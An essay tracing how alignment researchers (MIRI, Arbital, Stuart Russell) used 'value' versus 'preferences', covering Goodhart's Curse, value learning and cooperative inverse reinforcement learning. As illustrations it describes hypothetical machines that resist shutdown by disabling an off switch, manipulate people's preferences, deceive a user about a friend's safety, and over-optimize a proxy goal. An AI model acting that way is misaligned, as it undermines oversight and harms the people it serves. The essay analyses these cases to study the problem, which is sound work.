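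It could also make her preferences easier to meet by changing them, a danger Yudkowsky noticed in 2001. Forbidding it to influence her is no solution, because even asking her a question influences her. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied a related problem, in which an agent that is still learning its values has a motive to steer what it learns. He wrote of "values (or preferences)" as though the terms were interchangeable, although the two differ in Yudkowsky's example of the pill.

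Even a machine that does exactly what its operators intend may be inadequate, because they may not know what they intend. Soares gave the example of "do what I would want, if I had more knowledge and time to think". The machine could predict how moral arguments would change the operators' minds, but a powerful search for persuasive arguments might find some that cause psychotic breakdowns or religious conversions. The operators also could not reliably tell valid arguments from invalid ones, since a persuasive enough invalid argument would convince them that it was valid.

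Soares used "interests" when he asked for whom the machine should act. He warned that a shockingly small group might control the first superintelligence, and wrote that it should serve all of humanity and perhaps all sapient beings. He then asked how to resolve their "conflicting preferences", so he was not drawing a settled distinction between "preferences" as what people want and "interests" as what is good for them.

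MIRI had no single official word for the target, and its other papers vary in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* has "interests" in its title and a section headed "Value Specification". Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked how to align learning systems with "the interests of the operators", and a few lines later referred to the designers' intentions.

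### The Arbital definition

An explicit definition appeared on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained alignment theory in short linked articles. Its guide for contributors called for a glossary page whenever a technical term could be mistaken for ordinary English, and gave "value" as an example. The resulting entry, *Value*, defines the word as a "speaker-dependent variable" for our ultimate goal, meaning the property that the speaker wants "or 'should want'" to see in the final outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth.

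A speaker-dependent variable works somewhat like the word "home". Two party guests who both say they are going home will end up in different places, but they can still share advice about the trains. The entry also describes "value" as a metasyntactic placeholder, a programmers' term for a dummy name, like "foo", that stands in for whatever someone puts there later. Gabriel later observed that "value" can be a placeholder, but the Arbital entry had made that usage a rule.

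The phrase "or 'should want'" lets people with different metaethics use the word. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths can fill the blank with what she wants, and a realist can fill it with what everyone ought to want. The entry describes five views that the word covers:

| View | What "value" would be |
|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | What a large majority would agree is desirable after as much learning and reflection as possible |
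| Standard desires | Things people already prize, such as truth, happiness, love and achievement, perhaps in forms suited to future minds |
| Immediate goods | Particular results, such as a cure for cancer |
| Deflationary moral error theory | What the speaker happens to want, with no claim that it is right |
| Simple purpose | One easily stated thing that matters more than everything else |

People do talk one another out of their views, so the entry does not conclude that everyone has a private "value" and that there is nothing to discuss. It also notes that some goals are useless for cooperation. If Alice wants to own the whole world and would still want to after endless reflection, Bob and Carol cannot join her in that goal.

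The entry justifies using one word for such different aims on the grounds that many of the technical problems are the same. Whether the aim is human flourishing or merely not to be turned into paperclips, someone has to identify it to the machine, keep the machine's goals stable when it rewrites its own code, and leave a way to correct mistakes. The entry therefore separates choosing the end goal, which it calls the "value selection problem", from the value loading problem, which takes the chosen goal as its input. Researchers can work on value loading while people still disagree about the goal.

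The division is sensible, but the problems overlap less than the single word suggests. Soares's worry about dangerously persuasive arguments applies only if the aim depends on what people would conclude after reflection. At the other extreme, the entry cites Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who reportedly said that the only proper goal of any agent was to increase the compression of sensory information. A machine built for that aim would still need to keep it, but its builders would have little trouble stating it. The entry acknowledges that the technical priorities would then be different.

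According to *Superintelligence 20*, the philosopher Toby Ord linked the view that value is complex to moral anti-realism. Since anti-realism is relatively unpopular among academic philosophers, he thought people around LessWrong should be less confident that value is complex. One commenter defended the link by pointing out that science has often found simple laws beneath complicated appearances. Another answered that morality could be like zoology, which is not simple even though physics may be. I think the second commenter is right that realism alone does not make morality simple, because moral truths can be independent of what we think and still have many parts.

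### Two views the word cannot honestly cover

The entry excludes two views because anyone who held them would think the whole project of value alignment was a mistake. The entry calls it "disingenuous" to pretend that a placeholder could include them.

On the first view, every sufficiently powerful mind would find morality compelling, so a superintelligence would adopt it without anyone having to load it. Häggström thought this was probably false but not implausible enough to rule out. On the second view, respecting an AI's own natural desires matters most, and the best future is a diverse civilization in which humans and AIs pursue their own ends and trade with one another. If designing an AI's motives violates its rights, solving the value loading problem would be wrong.

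The entry labels the first view "moral internalism", and a reader objected that philosophers use this term for something else. In metaethics, it usually means that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated not to do it. That does not imply that all intelligent minds will make the same moral judgments, or make any. The reader asked for a new label, a warning about the non-standard use, or a section explaining the usual meaning.

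The objection is sound, and it applies to a second Arbital page. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* claims to use "standard metaethical terms" but describes internalism as the intuition that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone. If a machine that pursues only paperclips is possible, that intuition is false. The usual kind of internalism could still be true, because the machine may have no moral views at all. The mistake does not affect the entry's reasoning, because the excluded view would leave nothing to load, whatever it is called.

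### Why "value" is not the AI's utility function

For Dewey, the value was the function that the AI would learn and maximize. In the Arbital definition, "value" is instead the standard by which people judge the results of running an AI, and the AI's own goals may be quite different.

The entry illustrates this with a "genie", an AI that carries out orders. It aims to do what its users knowingly mean, and it lets them check their wishes before it acts. It doesn't need to understand flourishing or justice, because its users supply the judgment. Suppose they order it to end a drought, and it does so exactly as they meant, but the new rivers flood a city that they forgot to mention. The genie has succeeded in following its orders, but the outcome is terrible by the standard of "value". According to the entry, the alignment problem is solved only to the extent that running the genie leads to outcomes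 that are good from the humans' point of view.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* uses letters to distinguish the two senses. *V* is the humans' "true values", and *U* is the utility function that the AI ends up with. Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when a powerful agent maximizes *U* in the hope of getting *V*, and tends to find outcomes for which *U* is too high. He combined two ideas. The first is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, IBM once paid programmers per line of code, which rewarded them for writing longer programs. The second is an effect familiar from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

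The simplest case needs no malice and no biased estimates. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, used it in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*. Suppose each option has a true value *V*, and the machine sees only

*U* = *V* + *E*,

where *E* is random error. *V* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Take the options that score *U* = 4. *V* and *E* have the same distribution and must add up to 4, so neither is likely to have contributed more than the other, and each averages 2. The machine expects 4 if it takes its scores at face value, and it gets 2 on average. For other amounts of noise,

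average *V* = *U* × variance of *V* ÷ (variance of *V* + variance of *E*).

If the errors are three times as widely spread, their variance is 9, and options that score 4 have an average *V* of only 4 × 1 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

This is disappointing but not catastrophic. The option with the highest *U* is still the best bet, and a machine that searches a million options in the first case will typically find one with *U* near 6.9 and *V* near 3.4. If it could measure *V* directly, it would find an option with *V* of about 4.9. Arbital credits Garrabrant with a similar observation and says that nobody had yet convincingly stated the conditions under which the curse applies.

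Choosing the option with the highest *U* can turn out much worse when the relation between *U* and *V* doesn't hold at the extremes. In another of Garrabrant's examples, *U* is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and *V* is the remainder when we divide *U* by 1,000. The two are equal except when *U* is 1,000, which makes *V* 0. A perfect search for the highest *U* therefore picks an option worth nothing, even though a less thorough search would do well.

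An AI that treats *U* as an estimate and keeps learning, as Dewey's value learner does, can still end up with the wrong goal. To explain why, Arbital adds a third letter, *T*, for the target that the designers formally tell the AI to learn about. Suppose they define *T* as whatever human brains most want. At first the AI is unsure what that is, so it pays attention when people shout "stop!" Later it scans a brain and concludes that giving everyone heroin would best satisfy *T*. By then the shouting gives it no new information about *T*. *U* is now an accurate estimate of *T*, but *T* was never the same as *V*. More learning can't fix that, because it only brings *U* closer to *T*. The designers would have to choose a *T* that is closer to *V*.

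### Did "Value" mean what humans would ultimately endorse?

Yudkowsky and MIRI did not define "value" as what humans would ultimately endorse, and they mostly did not capitalize the word, though a common summary says they did both.

There is some evidence for the first half. The entry lists reflective equilibrium first among its views. Arbital's page on extrapolated volition presents a theory that the right things for us to want are those we would reach by extrapolating our present way of deciding. It compares this result to the number of apples on a table, which we can miscount but cannot change by taking a pill. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) also recommended "ideal preference theories of value" to people designing machine morality. These writers clearly found the idea attractive.

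But a theory of what value is differs from a definition of the word. The entry lists reflective equilibrium as one of five views, and people who hold the other four can use "value" without mentioning what humanity would endorse. If the summary were correct, someone who believed that only pleasure matters could not call a universe of hedonium valuable unless she also expected people to eventually endorse it. Under the Arbital definition she can, and she can discuss with Yudkowsky how to keep a machine's goals stable while disagreeing with him about what those goals should be. Another Arbital page, *Complexity of value*, treats reflective equilibrium as an example of a metaethics that might settle whether value is complex, which would be odd if the word already meant the outcome of reflection.

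The running text of the entry has "value" in lower case, usually in quotation marks. So does the running text of Soares's report. The capital V appears in page titles, in headings such as "Value Specification", in the name "Value Alignment Theory" and at the start of sentences. An earlier version of the entry capitalized "Fun" and "Normativity", which later became lower case, but it already had "value" in lower case.

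The other capital is the symbol *V*. It was in use by October 2017, when a reader used the same letters in a comment on the Goodhart page (Mind, 2017). But *U* is also a capital, and a later version of Garrabrant's model uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the measure. A reader who remembers the page title, the symbol and the talk of extrapolation might easily combine them into a doctrine of "Value". Anyone who capitalizes the word today should say the convention is their own.

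### Sotala's complaint

"Value" is useful as a placeholder only until someone has to build the machine. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, written at MIRI, Sotala (2016) complained that existing proposals for value learning, including extrapolation and methods that infer goals from behaviour, had not satisfactorily defined human values. This is a serious gap in a plan to have a machine learn them.

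The nearest formal concept was the utility function, but Sotala thought it left out too much. It treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a choice. In one experiment, children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they would receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. A drug addict may also crave a drug and wish not to crave it. The brain processes behind wanting something are also distinct from those behind liking it.

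A black box also gives no guidance in new circumstances. American law once held that landowners owned all the air above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. The change did landowners little harm and made air travel possible. A machine given only the fact that people preferred unlimited ownership, without their reasons, could not have predicted that they would accept the new rule.

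Sotala bases his own definition on the value function in reinforcement learning, which rates situations by expected reward. He suggests that human values are concepts the brain has formed from rewarding situations and now prizes for their own sake, with the rating stored partly as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling. For example, someone attacked on a particular street may come to dread the street itself. Moral intuitions would work in much the same way, so a person feels disgust at incest before thinking of any reason against it. A machine could map these concepts and feelings, predict how a person would resolve conflicts among them, and check its own plans against the map. It would not rewrite a person's brain to make her easier to please if doing so would violate her values.

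Sotala conceded that the theory was still too vague to make new predictions and did not fully explain inner conflict. It also answers only part of the question that the Arbital placeholder leaves open, because it describes only what people do value. Under this theory, a man who has learned to enjoy cruelty has cruelty among his values. Whether an AI should serve that value depends on the "should want" in the Arbital definition, which no description of his brain can settle. Others have since repeated Sotala's complaint. In 2024 Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, observed that writers often leave the meaning of "human values" at an intuitive level, and Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) titled their paper *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*.

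## 2014 to 2017: Russell writes of "value alignment"

While MIRI's researchers wrote about value loading, Stuart Russell was presenting much the same problem to mainstream computer scientists as "value alignment". Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. In 2014 he commented on a discussion called "The Myth of AI" at Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers. He said that the main danger came from machines that make high-quality decisions, not from machines becoming conscious or malicious. The quality of those decisions is measured by a utility function, presumably written by a human designer. He warned that this function might not match "the values of the human race", which he thought were extremely difficult to specify.

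In this comment, "utility function" refers to the machine's goal and "values" to what people care about. Russell explained mathematically why a mismatch matters. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a machine controls, the machine will often set the others to extreme levels. For example, a routing program that considers only speed and fuel might send every lorry in a city down the same residential street at 4 a.m. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2004 with his 245 components. Russell proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

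### Coffee, medals and jail

Russell developed the idea in his answer to Edge's 2015 annual question, where he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. He wrote that a machine that turns the reachable universe into paperclips may invent incredible technologies along the way, but its decisions are "still just plain dumb". AI researchers had treated the utility function as specified from outside the system, so they did not blame the system when the function was wrong. Russell argued that we do blame people in that position, because we expect them to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

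He suggested that machines could learn this through inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by inferring from someone's behaviour what reward they are pursuing. For example, a household robot that watches its owner make coffee learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said the robot should work out that coffee belongs to "the human value function in the morning".

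This is "value" in the technical sense, since wanting coffee is not a moral position. But Russell also wanted machines to learn from books, films and the web, which record "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why", as he told Quanta Magazine. In the Edge answer he compared this evidence to customary international law, which is based on what states do out of a sense of obligation.

A robot would learn different things from these sources. It can learn that a burglar wants jewellery by watching him at work, which is evidence of his utility function. It has to watch the trial or read about it to learn that other people condemn burglary, which is evidence of a society's values in the moral sense. Russell used "human values" for both the utility function and the moral values without noting the change in meaning. Neither use depends on moral realism, because prison sentences show what a society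 condemns whether or not it is right to do so.

In his Edge answer, Russell predicted that his proposal would turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector". He made the same prediction in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides from about the same time, after noting that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ across individuals and cultures. But a later slide reads, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" He was answering critics who called such concerns Luddite, and meant that AI researchers should regard beneficial outcomes as part of their own job, as fusion researchers regard containment.

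The two remarks are compatible. An engineer doesn't need an ethicist to know that a household robot shouldn't cook the family cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. This was Russell's favourite example of a robot missing something obvious. But when people disagree about what a machine should do, someone has to decide whose wishes prevail. Asked about such disagreements, Russell told Quanta Magazine that machines could perhaps err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict. He thought this might be difficult, and that "a values industry" was unavoidable.

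Russell was already using the word "preferences". In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) wrote of aligning the values of powerful AI systems with "our own values and preferences", and described inverse reinforcement learning as a way to infer preferences. They tended to add the adjective "ethical" when they meant the moral sense. They called the question of what counts as good behaviour in each application an "ethical question", and suggested that some learning methods could imitate the way humans acquire "ethical values". They did not define any of these terms.

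### Three principles about "human values"

Russell, in *AI*, his slides for a MIRI colloquium in 2016, reduced the proposal to three ideas:

1. The robot's only objective is to maximize "the realization of human values".
2. At first, the robot is uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

He repeated these in January 2017 in the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, and with small changes in an essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The essay adds that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself.

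The second principle makes the machine willing to be corrected. A robot that is certain it must fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because, in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. If the robot is instead unsure what people value, it can expect a person to switch it off only when it is about to do something she would regret. Its objective is to avoid such things too, so it leaves the switch alone. This depends on the person being sensible, because the robot's objective is what people value, which is not always what they order it to do. Russell said in 2017, for example, that a self-driving car taking a five-year-old to preschool should probably not let the child switch it off on the road.

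In the essay, Russell defines utility, value functions and rewards in their technical senses. To show how utility differs from reward, he describes a person in a garden who gets a positive reward for smelling a rose and a negative one for pricking a finger. The utility of being in the garden depends on all the rewards still to come, so it is very different for someone about to get married and someone about to start a long prison sentence.

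This passage does not define the "human values" in the three principles, and Russell used the technical terms loosely in the slides. In 2015 he had written that inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, but in the 2016 slides he wrote that it infers a "value function". Under either description, a robot following the first principle would help people do well by their own scoring. Russell returned to the moral sense of "values" in the closing questions of his 2017 slides, where he asked where human value systems come from and whether the work would make us better people.

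He gave a plainer definition in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. After stating the first principle, he said that by "values" he meant "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like", not "touchy-feely, goody-goody values". Under this definition, a selfish or cruel person's values count too. He used the cat example again, explaining that the robot cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Both are kinds of worth to the family. Many people would add that cooking a pet wrongs the animal, but Russell's explanation doesn't need that claim.

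Later in the talk, Russell returned to moral questions when he turned from one person's preferences to those of many people. He said the robot must respect everybody's preferences and somehow weigh them against one another. In one example, a digital assistant learns that its owner's anniversary dinner clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general, and arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed. In another, a robot refuses to make dinner for its tired and hungry owner because people in South Sudan need its help more urgently. The first machine gives other people too little weight, and the second gives its owner less than most buyers would accept. Knowing exactly what each person prefers would not settle how much weight each should get. Russell said that economists, sociologists and moral philosophers had studied the problem, and that he was looking for their help.

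Russell defined values as what people would prefer. This was already close to the wording of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, which uses "preferences" in all three of its principles.

### Value alignment as a game

The 2017 essay presents one mathematical framework as an instance of all three principles. The framework comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper formally defines the value alignment problem and starts from two faults in a plan where a robot watches a person, infers her reward function and adopts it.

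The first fault is that a robot that adopted its owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. The second is that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as though nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where she keeps the spare beans or what to do if the pot gets too hot. The robot also never asks what a button does.

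Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. Each round, both see the state of the world, choose their actions and receive the same reward,

*R*(state, human's action, robot's action; θ).

The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the parameters of the reward function, such as how much the human likes coffee. The human knows θ and the robot does not, but both know how likely each possible θ was at the start. The robot updates its estimate by watching what she does. Because the players share one payoff, both gain when she teaches and the robot learns, though no rule requires either.

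The paper compares this to the economists' principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to design incentives for an employee who has desires of her own. A robot has no desires of its own, so misalignment "arises entirely from the information asymmetry". If its designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. No conflict could remain in this game once the robot knew θ, whereas in an ordinary clash of values, two people can know everything about each other's views on euthanasia and still disagree.

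### Harriet's paperclips and staples

The paper illustrates the game with office supplies. Russell later retold the example with prices in dollars and the characters from *Human Compatible*, a human named Harriet and her robot, Robbie.

A paperclip is worth *p* dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − *p* dollars. Robbie knows only that *p* is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. Robbie watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

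Suppose first that Harriet ignores Robbie. Two paperclips are worth 2*p* to her, one of each is worth *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − *p*). She makes two paperclips if *p* is above 50 cents, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 50 cents.

Suppose that Robbie expects her to behave like this and sees her make two paperclips. He concludes that *p* is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. He needs only the average, because the worth of any batch is linear in *p*. He expects 90 paperclips to be worth 90 × 0.75 = $67.50 to her, while 50 of each are always worth $50, so he makes the paperclips. By the same reasoning, if she makes two staples, he makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, he takes *p* to be 0.5. Ninety of either item would then be worth $45, so he makes 50 of each.

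Harriet can predict these responses, so she should count Robbie's output as well as her own:

| Harriet makes | Robbie then makes | Total worth to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2*p* + 90*p* = 92*p* |
| One of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − *p*) |

Making two paperclips is now her best choice only if 92*p* is greater than 51, so *p* must be above 51/92, or about 55.4 cents. She makes two staples only if *p* is below 41/92, or about 44.6 cents. Between those prices, she makes one of each.

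If a paperclip is worth 52 cents to her, for example, two are worth $1.04, which is 4 cents more than one of each. But if she made two paperclips, Robbie would make 90 paperclips, worth $46.80. Making one of each would lead him to make a mixed batch worth $50, which is $3.20 more.

Robbie has no reason to change his responses once he realizes what she is doing. If she makes two paperclips, he now infers that *p* is above 55.4 cents, with an average of about 77.7 cents, so he expects 90 paperclips to be worth about $70. If she makes one of each, he still infers an average of 50 cents. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

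Most of the benefit comes from Robbie's watching. If he paid no attention to Harriet, he would make 50 of each, and together they would produce goods worth $51.50 to her on average. If he watched and she acted as though she were alone, the average would rise to $69. Her deliberate teaching adds only about 27 cents, but that brings the average to within a cent of what they could achieve if Robbie had known *p* from the start.

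Teaching helped in a larger simulation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. When the human simply maximized reward, the path went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching path also visited the second-best area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had seen the teaching paths did better on every measure.

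### An exchange rate

Robbie learns about an exchange rate. If *p* is 60 cents, a paperclip is worth 1.5 staples to Harriet. The 55.4-cent threshold follows from the production figures and the assumption that the players share a payoff, so it would be the same if they were producing hospital beds and prison cells. Robbie could then learn how many cells Harriet would give up for a bed, but he could not learn from the game that she wants too many cells. In this sense, "value" implies no moral judgment. The designers do make one moral choice before the game starts, when they decide that the robot should serve Harriet.

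The paper's wording fits this reading. Its abstract says that a robot needs to align its values with those of the humans around it. In the formal part, the players' best joint strategy maximizes "value", meaning the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In the office example, θ describes the human's "preference" for paperclips over staples.

The basic game also leaves out the problems that led Yudkowsky to extrapolation. Harriet knows exactly what she wants, so Robbie never has to work out what she would want if she knew more. Her θ cannot change, so he has nothing to gain by persuading her to prefer staples. Russell was aware that real people don't always know what they want or act on it. In the January 2017 slides, he put "knows" in quotation marks when he wrote that the human knows the value function, and added that she usually acts according to it.

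Later researchers kept the structure but renamed what the robot has to learn. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes θ as the human's objective, and *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines value alignment as ensuring that robots optimize for what people want. Russell came to call the games "assistance games", as he explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the robot estimate a person's "taste" and maximize her utility. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the hidden goal is a Tetris shape the human wants to build from blocks.

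The games have also grown. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies mostly gave the robot about ten possible goals or fewer, while its own version has about 10⁴⁰⁰. The paper notes that θ can represent any information that specifies the shared task. For a coding assistant, it could be the tests a finished program has to pass.

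## 2016 to 2019: Russell replaces "values" with "preferences"

In April 2016 the online magazine Slate published *How to Be Good*, Adam Elkus's attack on Russell's plan to have machines learn human values (Elkus, 2016). Drawing on Russell's interview with Quanta Magazine, Elkus wrote that the question was not whether machines could obey human values but "which humans ought to decide those values". *Too smart for our own good?*, a reply to his article republished by the Future of Life Institute, gives more of his argument. He thought that few values are universal, and that programmers could not escape the question by having machines learn from observation. He asked whether a machine would learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a silent film that favours the Ku Klux Klan. He also complained that Russell's talk of trade-offs assumed a utilitarian machine, and he doubted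 that "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" had the right to determine a machine's values.

Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, answered that Russell had raised the question himself. In a talk at CERN that January, he had listed differences between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. A machine could also watch every film rather than learn from just one, read the reviews and follow how public reactions changed over the years.

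That answers the point about *The Birth of a Nation* but not the point about power. Elkus had said that no amount of data would settle who should have the power to make AI obey their values. Conn agreed that somebody would have to decide, and suggested societies, officials, policy makers and the robots' owners.

A different complaint appeared in January 2017 on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. An analyst had just asked researchers at a conference on beneficial AI what they meant by "value-aligned AI". They typically answered "the user's values", although Russell had written of the values of the human race. The analyst pointed out that political scientists and economists would call what a user values a preference. What the user prefers is valuable from one person's point of view, whereas an objective value, if moral realists are right that there are any, holds regardless of what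 anyone prefers.

The analyst imagined an app meant to be its user's best friend. It notices that she is stressed and clears all her meetings, including those she needs to attend. If she dislikes people, it learns to act on that too. The analyst therefore wanted an AI that understood rights and obligations and knew when to refuse. A reader replied that a good model of even one person's wishes would have to include the effects on everyone around her. If it left them out, the machine would do things that she herself would find unacceptable, unless she was an extreme narcissist.

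Whether or not he had read the post, Russell came to agree with its claim that what he had been calling values were preferences. But he did not conclude, as the post had, that machines also needed a theory of morality.

### The new wording and the reason for it

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, restated his three principles. The left-hand column has the wording that Russell (2017) used on his slides:

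| January 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| The robot's only objective is to maximize the realization of human values | The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences |
| The robot is initially uncertain about what those values are | The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are |
| The best source of information about human values is human behavior | The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior |

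Russell also changed "best" to "ultimate". He wanted the third principle to tie preferences to choices. He thought it was probably meaningless to say that a person had a preference if it would never affect any of their choices, actual or hypothetical.

He starts his explanation of the noun with what he calls the most common misunderstanding of his work, that he wants to install "a single, idealized value system" of his own design in machines. He quotes the phrase about cisgender scientists as an example. An endnote cites Elkus's article for the phrase and says the article misinterprets a journalist's brief interview.

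Russell blamed the confusion partly on "value" having both a moral sense and a technical one, meaning how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He intended the technical sense, since he wanted machines to bring him the right pizza and not accidentally destroy the human race. He used "preferences" instead because that word "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality".

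The change was therefore mainly in presentation. Russell had already said in his TED talk two years earlier that by values he meant what people would prefer their lives to be like. In the same passage of the book, he warns against putting "values (or preferences)" into a machine, because anyone who tries will probably get them wrong. A fixed list of preferences would be as dangerous as a fixed list of values. Russell guards against a bad list with the second principle, under which the machine never treats its list as final.

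Russell answered the question "whose values?" by proposing that the machine keep a separate, uncertain model of each person. He thought eight billion models were feasible, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat there, but it would not adopt the household's vegetarianism as its own, so it would still cook steak for neighbours who borrowed it for a dinner party.

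Russell also argues that a machine wouldn't copy the bad behaviour it observed, any more than criminologists become criminals. He describes an official who demands bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university education. The machine learns that the official badly wants his children to be educated, and looks for a way to help that doesn't harm others. This is a good reply to the worry about the best-friend app, at least where the harm is only a means to something innocent.

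Russell still sometimes used the word "values". On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he still had to explain that "value alignment" did not mean building machines with values identical to ours. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he introduced the new principles by saying that technology should respond to "human values and needs, whatever they are". But the new term spread, and Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described the approach as one in which machines seek to satisfy human preferences.

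### Two films and a cup of coffee

Russell used "preferences" in a much broader sense than everyday English, where a preference can be as slight as a liking for window seats. If you watched two films, each showing a life you might lead, in enough detail and breadth to amount to a virtual experience, you could say which life you preferred, or that you were indifferent. Russell's "preferences" include everything that might affect your answer, however far in the future.

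Nobody can make this comparison, but the thought experiment is useful for separating preferences from choices people make with little information. Suppose a careers adviser asks a school-leaver whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. She may not know how much coal dust would bother her, how to make the best of either career, or how long the local mine will stay open. Her answer is evidence about her preference, but it could be wrong.

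Russell could also be wrong about his own preferences. He had never tasted durian, which some people call the finest fruit in the world and others compare to sewage. He didn't know whether he would like it, but he thought the question had a true answer. A robot might discover the answer before he did, by detecting a genetic tendency to hate the taste.

This makes his preferences similar to informed preferences, but the films supply only information. Russell says that your choice depends on who you are now, so watching the films need not make you kinder. A man who would choose the film in which his neighbour is ruined prefers that life.

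The thought experiment also works less well for things outside a person's own experience. In Soares's example, a machine abandons a woman's friend and tells her he is safe. A film of her life alone would show only that she was enjoying herself, so the film would also have to show what happened to her friend. She would then be comparing two versions of the world, not just two experiences. Russell needs this wider reading because he says that people's preferences extend to the well-being of others. They also extend to how things come about. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, being carried to the summit by Robbie won't satisfy her preference.

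Even first-hand experience may not settle what someone prefers. Russell described an experiment with two trials. In one, people kept a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds, with the water one degree warmer. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained this by distinguishing the self that has an experience from the self that remembers it, which gives most weight to the worst moment and the end. Anyone who judges two films after watching them must also rely on memory. Russell did not think this made the judgment a mistake. Someone may prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, even though the second set has a higher total.

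An order gives a machine much less information than a film would. Suppose Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station has none, so he goes to the nearest town, 200 miles away, and comes back ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. Robbie has treated the order as a goal to achieve no matter what, whereas Russell wanted him to treat it as evidence about what Harriet prefers.

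One proposal is that Harriet's order means she prefers coffee to no coffee, all other things being equal. That is safe but not very useful, because other things seldom stay equal. Coffee costs money, and Robbie can't tell from the proposal how much she would pay. Russell therefore turned to the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners infer more than a speaker's words literally mean. Since Harriet asked for coffee, she presumably believes that she can get some nearby at a reasonable price. If it costs $22, Robbie should report back before buying it. If she only wants something to wake her up, she may be just as happy with tea or a cola.

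On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Russell called a person's request to a machine "a little local manifestation" of their overall preference structure. For example, a passenger who asks a self-driving car to take her to the airport cares about more than catching her flight. If the hospital calls to say that her child has been run over, she will want to go there instead, even though her underlying preferences haven't changed.

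### Did Russell want to avoid moral realism?

In the passage where Russell explains the word "preferences", he rejects the idea that he would build a single value system into every machine, and the idea that machines need "ethics" to resolve moral dilemmas. A common summary holds that he chose the word to avoid moral realism, but he does not give that reason, and moral realism doesn't come up in the passage. Neither rejection requires a view about whether there are moral truths. A moral realist could also object to Russell installing his own values, because they might be false.

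Russell argues that moral dilemmas, by definition, have good arguments on both sides, and that machines could resolve most of them the wrong way, "whatever that is", without causing a catastrophe. He says the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma. In an endnote, he concedes that anti-natalists think it wrong to have children because to live is to suffer. If human existence is a dilemma, he supposes he does want machines to resolve that one "the right way".

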